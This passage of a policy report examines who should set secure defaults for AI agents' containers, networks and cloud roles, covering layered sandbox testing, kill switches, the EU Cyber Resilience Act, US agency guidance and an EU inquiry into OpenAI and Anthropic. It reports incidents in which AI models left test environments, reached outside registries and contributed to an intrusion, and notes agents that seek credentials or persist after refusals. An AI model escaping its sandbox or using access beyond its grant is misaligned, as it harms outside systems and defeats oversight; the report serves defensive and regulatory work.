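| Download an approved library and run the project's tests | Both work |

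The last row matters as much as the others because a team that works around a broken baseline probably won't tell the people who maintain it.

Two layers can also hide each other's failures. If the pod's network policy stops a connection, nobody learns whether the firewall behind it would have stopped it too. Podala Narasimha proposes turning off the upper layers in a test environment and confirming that the lowest one prevents the harm by itself. Each layer also has its own rules, which can become inconsistent as different teams edit them, so the test should compare each layer's rules with the recorded exceptions.

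METR acknowledges that Hawk doesn't yet test a sandbox for ways out before a run. It tells users to inspect the final settings for entries that allow access to the whole internet. When a proxy handles the traffic, users need to check the proxy's own policy, because the usual list of allowed sites is empty. OpenAI is building automated tests that use its own models to look for weaknesses, which is sensible because a fixed list of checks covers only the routes out that someone thought of.

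Operators should also practise stopping an agent. Podala Narasimha recommends a single action that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its pods, cuts off their network access and ends its sessions with other tools. OpenAI is developing a way to halt every run of a given kind at once, which would have been useful in July, when hundreds of agents were running simultaneously.

Introducing a new model also changes the environment, even if every setting stays the same, as AISI found with its open test network. Operators should therefore rerun the tests, with the new model trying to escape the environment, before giving it its first real task.

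## Who should set the defaults?

Infrastructure makers should set the defaults, because their choices apply to customers who never look at the settings. Agent makers should ship their products already confined, and the organisations that deploy agents should decide on exceptions. The law requires only parts of this. The European Union's requirement that software be sold with secure defaults applies from December 2027 and excludes most cloud services.

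### How a default falls between the parties

Cloud providers divide security work with their customers under the shared-responsibility model. AWS calls its own part security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs the virtual machines. The customer's part, which AWS calls security "in" the cloud, covers the data, the roles, the network rules and the operating system on each machine. On a managed Kubernetes service, the provider also runs the API server, but the customer still decides what each pod may do.

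This works well for settings that somebody chooses, since AWS can't know which storage bucket a customer's program should read. Responsibility for a default is harder to assign, because the provider sets it but the customer is accountable for it. Suppose the test-repair agent's pod can obtain the machine's cloud role. AWS has done its part, because the metadata service is working as designed. The customer is responsible for setting the hop limit that would have stopped the agent, but may never have heard of it. Nobody decided that the agent should have the role, even though both sides followed the model.

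Providers sometimes respond with a warning, as AWS did for AgentCore's generated roles. A warning makes it clearer that the customer is responsible, but it leaves the default unchanged.

Agents also involve parties that the two-sided model leaves out, such as the AI model's developer and outside testers. In both the Irregular and Kimi K3 tests, it was unclear which party should have checked the network.

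Putting one company in charge of everything doesn't solve the problem either. In the Kiro outage, Amazon had deployed its own agent on its own cloud, and Amazon said someone still misconfigured the role. It's more useful to ask who should be responsible for each setting.

### What each party can do

An infrastructure vendor can protect every new customer with a single change, including small companies with no security staff. The main drawback is that the same change can break harmless programs, as Docker's first response to Copy Fail did. Vendors therefore tend to exempt existing customers, so the protection spreads slowly. Vendors also don't know what each task requires. They can block containers from using the machine's role, which few containers need, but they can't pick the one package registry that a particular test requires.

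Customers also complain far more about restrictions than about unnecessary access, so a vendor that listens only to complaints will keep its defaults too open. This is a good argument for some outside requirement.

Deployers know what the agent is for, which data matters and who would suffer if it leaked. They can also try a restriction on their own systems and undo it if something fails. But Datadog's surveys suggest that they rarely check the defaults. Some of this is carelessness, but a team may also depend on hundreds of settings.

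A closed default makes better use of what deployers know. If the test-repair agent can't download a library, someone has to ask for access to the registry, and the team then considers whether the agent should have it. With an open network, nobody has a reason to raise the question.

Agent makers know the model best. They have seen in testing whether it searches for credentials or keeps going after a refusal, and they can update the product for all its users. Their defaults matter most on developers' own machines, which CoSAI calls the most common place to run agents today. No infrastructure team manages the network there, so the agent's own sandbox may be the only barrier. OpenAI ships Codex with network access off, which shows that a commercial coding agent can start with a restrictive setting.

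However, an agent maker doesn't know the site where its agent runs, so it can't tell whether a key in a project folder opens a test database or the production one. Limits built into the agent's own software can also fail along with it, so CoSAI wants something other than the agent to enforce isolation. CoSAI also points out that the leading developers are still planning some of the controls it recommends. For example, Anthropic's July roadmap lists allowlists for outgoing traffic as a goal. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, the developer can't control the environment in which other people run it.

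These differences suggest a division of the work.

| Party | What it should set | For the test-repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure makers | Closed defaults for access that few workloads need | No machine role and no service-account token in the pod |
| Agent makers | A sandbox that is already on, with the network closed, and a list of what the agent needs to run | Commands start with no network access |
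| Deployers | Exceptions for particular tasks | Downloads from one registry |

Whoever ships a default should answer for its effects until a customer knowingly changes it. The deployer would still be responsible for any exception it grants. Vendors would lose some convenience and some new customers, so they are unlikely to accept this responsibility everywhere unless customers or regulators insist.

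### What law and official guidance require

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) comes closest to requiring manufacturers to set secure defaults. From December 11, 2027, hardware and software sold in the EU must come "with a secure by default configuration". A manufacturer and a business customer can agree otherwise only for a tailor-made product. Products must also limit their attack surface, and they must record relevant internal activity unless the user opts out of the recording.

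The Act lists container runtime systems among the "important" products that face stricter checks before sale. Operating systems and identity management software are on the list too. But its reach over the defaults that matter for agents is uneven:

- **Cloud services** are mostly outside it. They count only where a product needs them to work and the product's manufacturer is responsible for their design. The EU's NIS 2 Directive covers medium-sized and larger cloud providers instead, and deals with how they manage security risks. The hop limit on an AWS machine and the roles that AgentCore generates are therefore probably beyond the duty to ship secure defaults.
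- **Open-source software** is outside the full duty if its makers don't earn money from it. Foundations that support such software for commercial use get a lighter set of rules. The Kubernetes project would probably come under those, while a company that sells its own version of Kubernetes would have to meet the full duty.
- **Coding agents** may be covered even if they are free. The Act treats software as commercial if the manufacturer uses it to make money from other services, and a free agent that brings in paying users for a model seems to fit.
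- **Older products** escape unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after the date.

The requirements don't mention AI agents or say which settings are secure. They depend on the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so a manufacturer could argue that an open container network is safe for its product's intended purpose. That argument is getting weaker, because manufacturers must also tell users about serious risks from foreseeable misuse, and people now run agents in containers so often that an assessment that ignored this use would be hard to defend.

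One part of the Act, manufacturers' reporting duties, has applied since September 11, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026).

In the United States, official advice on software defaults is mostly voluntary. Since 2023, the cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners have urged software makers to make products "secure by design" and "secure by default", and to take responsibility for their customers' security. They also suggest replacing hardening guides, which list what a customer must tighten, with "loosening guides", which explain the risk of relaxing each setting. AWS's warning about AgentCore roles is like a hardening guide, because customers have to read it to become safe.

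On May 1, the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance specifically on agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Many companies already go well beyond these limits by letting coding agents work near production systems.

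The agencies divide their advice among developers, vendors and operators of agents. Developers should build in fail-safe defaults and detailed logging, and give each agent its own identity. Operators should limit privileges to what the task requires and issue short-lived credentials for powerful actions. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies include outgoing network traffic among the actions where a mistake could have serious consequences.

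Under the heading "Secure by default", the agencies advise that an agent should fail gracefully and should stop and consult a person when it is uncertain, but they don't specify what network access or credentials it should start with. They also give no separate role to the companies that make containers, clusters and clouds, so their guidance leaves most of the defaults in this field to the operator.

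NIST's general catalogue of security controls is more specific about settings. US federal agencies must apply it, which means choosing the most restrictive settings that still let a system do its job. For all but low-impact systems, they must also block network traffic by default and allow exceptions. These rules fit agents well, though they weren't written for them. In August 2025, NIST proposed versions of the catalogue adapted to AI, called control overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation began a separate effort on agent standards in February 2026. Private companies can use this work voluntarily.

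| Rule or guidance | Addressed to | Binding? | Mentions agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU | Yes, with the duty on defaults from December 2027 | Not in its security requirements |
| CISA's secure-by-design guidance | Software makers | No | No |
| The six agencies' 2026 guidance | Developers, vendors and operators of agents | No | Yes |
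| NIST's control catalogue | US federal agencies | Yes, for those agencies | No |
| NIST's proposed overlays | Organisations that build or use AI | No | Yes |

### The European Commission's inquiry

The EU's AI Act regulates the developers of AI models, and the European Commission may soon use it to examine how they run their tests. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies.

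The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Since August 2, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Euronews) that both companies had volunteered documents before the formal requests, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

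The AI Office asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of. That question fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's, because Claude had nothing to break out of. To cover both cases, the Commission also needs to ask who checked the network settings before each test.

#### Does the research exemption apply?

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these tests. Its definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover testing. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says there is no consensus. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around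 the moment a company puts something on the market.

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that a developer's duties for a model last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases.

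The wording more plainly supports the exemption, but the Commission has the better practical argument, because an unreleased model can damage a stranger's systems just as a released one can. The two views may be easiest to reconcile when the company later sells the model, since it could then owe duties for the model's entire development. They are hard to reconcile when the model stays inside the company, like the one that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic may find it harder to rely on the exemption, because only one of the three models in its first disclosure was an unreleased research model. That would still depend on whether the other two were on sale when the tests took place.

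The Commission has already applied part of the Act to testing. It acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a registry of software packages (Soares). If the Act requires a report on such an incident, it's harder to argue that the Act exempts testing entirely.

A decision against the companies could make closed test networks a legal expectation for model developers. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators specify the measures they could demand, possibly including limits on internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems. This would address the default that mattered most in the summer's incidents, but it wouldn't change the AWS or Kubernetes defaults for an ordinary customer's agent. In a text available in April,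 the Commission described its thinking on agents as "only preliminary" (European Commission).

Gori raises a related problem with the EU's product liability rules, which let manufacturers argue that a product left their control against their will. For AI, he asks whether it should be enough that the company didn't want the harm, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it. Under the second approach, a developer would need evidence that it had closed the network and tested it before the run, so Anthropic's prompt telling Claude that it had no internet access wouldn't be enough.
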